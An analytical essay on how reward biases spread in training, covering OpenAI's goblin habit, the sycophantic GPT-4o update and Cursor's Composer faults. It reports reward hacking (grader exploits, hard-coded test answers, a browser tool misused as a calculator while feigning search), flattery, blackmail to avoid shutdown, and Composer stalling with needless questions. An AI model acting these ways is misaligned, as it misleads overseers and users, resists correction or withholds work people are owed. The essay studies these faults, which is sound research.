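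OpenAI used a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality during reinforcement learning. In an audit of that training, its coding agent, Codex, compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same tasks that contained neither word. The Nerdy reward tended to score the answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

If the reward had no connection with these words, one would expect about 50%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or say how much the scores differed. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with the reward favouring the creatures in 16 of them. If the datasets were independent, chance would produce a result at least that high about 1.3% of the time. The audit also picked out this reward from several, which makes a chance result more likely. But it would be an odd coincidence if the audit had, by chance, picked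 out the reward for the personality in which the goblins were concentrated.

The comparison held the task fixed but not the rest of the answer. Answers with goblins may have scored higher because they were more playful, which the reward was supposed to favour. To test whether the reward was biased towards creatures or towards playfulness in general, OpenAI could have replaced each goblin with an equally playful metaphor and rescored the answer. Whether the habit spreads doesn't depend on which bias it was, since the covariance result applies whatever the reason for the higher scores.

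### How the habit spread

The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without it. For example, if the rate had tripled from 2% to 6% with the prompt, it would have risen from about 0.02% to 0.06% without it. This is probably because all prompts share the same weights, as in the experiments on cultural values.

OpenAI also describes a feedback loop through the training data. The reward made creature words more common in the model's answers, and OpenAI used some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. The words for raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become tics too, although most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

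GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but its outputs mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4's did. This fits the idea that a reward's bias can reach a later model through that model's training data. However, GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so its own training may also have included the faulty reward.

An independent experiment suggests that the data may have mattered a lot. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small language models on answers that always mentioned a goblin, and varied the system prompt. When they trained with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that line. The mention rate was 61.9 percentage points higher with it than the average across other prompts. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B with "You are a helpful assistant", it mentioned goblins in 60% of answers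 with that prompt and 51% with others.

Their explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour in every context. Training under a prompt that evokes a similar persona changes behaviour everywhere, while training under a more distinctive prompt has a local effect. Across 120 fine-tuned models, habits spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt was further from its default.

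In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained the goblin habit in two stages, first with no system prompt and then with one of three system prompts. They measured the average mention rate under prompts not used in the second stage. It was 0.4% after the second stage alone, 46% after the first stage alone, and 68% after both. So training under a special prompt could spread the habit to other prompts once general training had introduced it. OpenAI's feedback loop would create these conditions by putting creature words into the general fine-tuning data.

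These models were trained to imitate examples rather than maximise a reward, and they were probably far smaller than ChatGPT's. In the same study's reinforcement-learning experiment, an unwanted behaviour spread without any such data. Qwen3-4B was trained under a system prompt for programmers and learned to exploit a faulty grader in 50% of its answers, and in 54% even when the system prompt forbade it. Adding a KL penalty only on answers given without a system prompt cut the exploitation to at most 0.2% under all four prompts tested and kept most of the gain in accuracy. An ordinary KL penalty of the same strength also stopped the exploitation but lost most of that gain.

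### What OpenAI removed, and what remains unclear

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the faulty reward from training and filtered creature words out of the training data. These changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, is never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant.

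Removing the reward and the data together made sense for a product, but if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, researchers couldn't tell from that which had mattered more. OpenAI has published no training run that removes only the reward.

Still, this is unusually direct evidence that training amplifies a reward's biases, because OpenAI measured a preference in the reward and watched the corresponding habit grow during training. It doesn't show mode collapse, because OpenAI counted creature words and did not measure variety. A rare habit can even add variety as it spreads. If the share of answers with a goblin rises from 1% to 10%, the chance that only one of two answers has a goblin rises from 2% to 18%. Variety in this trait starts to fall only once more than half the answers have it.

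OpenAI also refers only to a "reward signal", which could have come from a reward model trained on people's comparisons, a language model judging answers against a description of the personality, or something else. If it came from a language model judge, the preference for goblins would be weak evidence about the biases of reward models in the usual sense.

### The flattering update

A year earlier, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April it had decided the behaviour was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

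OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT's reinforcement learning combines several rewards, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift.

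Changing the mix of rewards could make a model more flattering even if neither reward changes. Suppose the primary reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than other answers on average, and the ratings-based reward scores them 0.6 higher. With weights of 90% and 10%, flattery lowers the total reward by 0.12. With weights of 70% and 30%, it raises the total by 0.04, so training would make the model more flattering.

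Whether the ratings were biased depends on what one takes the true reward to be. They may have accurately recorded what users liked at that moment, but they favoured flattery too much to be a good guide to what serves users over time. OpenAI said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be strongest when the rater also wrote the prompt, as happens with ratings of this kind.

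The essay *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the sycophancy to training on these ratings. OpenAI is more cautious, saying that each change looked beneficial individually but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To find out how much the ratings mattered, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with one change removed at a time, and it has published no such experiment.

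OpenAI did not catch the problem in testing. Its offline evaluation results were generally good, but none of the evaluations it used to decide whether to launch tracked sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which give the new model to a small number of users and compare their reactions, and these users seemed to like it. But the measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the new reward. If users reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the A/B test, so the test can't reveal the error.

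Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, although they were not explicitly testing for sycophancy. OpenAI launched it anyway because of good results with users, and later called this the wrong decision. The company said it would add sycophancy tests and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch.

### Cursor's coding model

Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on signals from real users, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes two faults that this training produced. One was that Composer, which calls tools to read files or run commands, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, and discarded examples never received a negative reward.

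The other fault came from a reward based partly on the edits Composer made to users' code. Composer began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, and its editing rate fell sharply. For example, if a good edit scores 1, a bad edit scores −1 and a question scores 0, an edit with a 30% chance of being good scores −0.4 on average, so training favours asking a question.

Cursor began counting invalid calls as failures and changed the reward for edits to stabilise the editing rate. It explains the fault in each reward more precisely than OpenAI does in either of its accounts. The fault in the edit reward is closer to a loss of variety, since one kind of response was displacing another. But Cursor designed both reward rules, so their faults are not evidence about the biases of a learned reward model.

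### What developers notice and report

All these accounts come from the developers, and only they have the data needed to check them. *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture* points out that OpenAI's goblin account lacks absolute rates and confidence intervals, and doesn't separate the effects of the prompt, the reward and the fine-tuning data. Without absolute rates, a 175% rise could be from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, or from 4 in 100 to 11.

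A developer's explanation can also change. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) revisits experiments in which AI models facing fictional dilemmas blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, Anthropic first suspected that post-training had reinforced this behaviour, but now believes that it came from the pretrained model and that post-training failed to suppress it.

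Reported incidents are also a skewed sample, because people report what strikes them as odd. A goblin in an answer about accounting stands out. But if ChatGPT gave thousands of users nearly the same short-story plot, each would see only one copy and might be happy with it. Reported incidents therefore can't show how often reward-model bias reduces variety, and they probably under-represent losses of variety from any cause.

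Developers can find less conspicuous habits by looking for them systematically. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* quotes an example from Anthropic's report on the model, which sometimes passed coding tests by returning the expected values directly. User testing missed this habit because it was rare in normal use, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts.

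Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a broader method at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next response, and searched the responses for misbehaviour. In a retrospective test, this would have caught a form of reward hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The method was less reliable at predicting how common this behaviour would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

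The graders in that study judged one response at a time, so they could not have detected a loss of variety. A developer could adapt the method by having the old and new models each write several responses to the same conversation, then comparing how much each model's responses vary.
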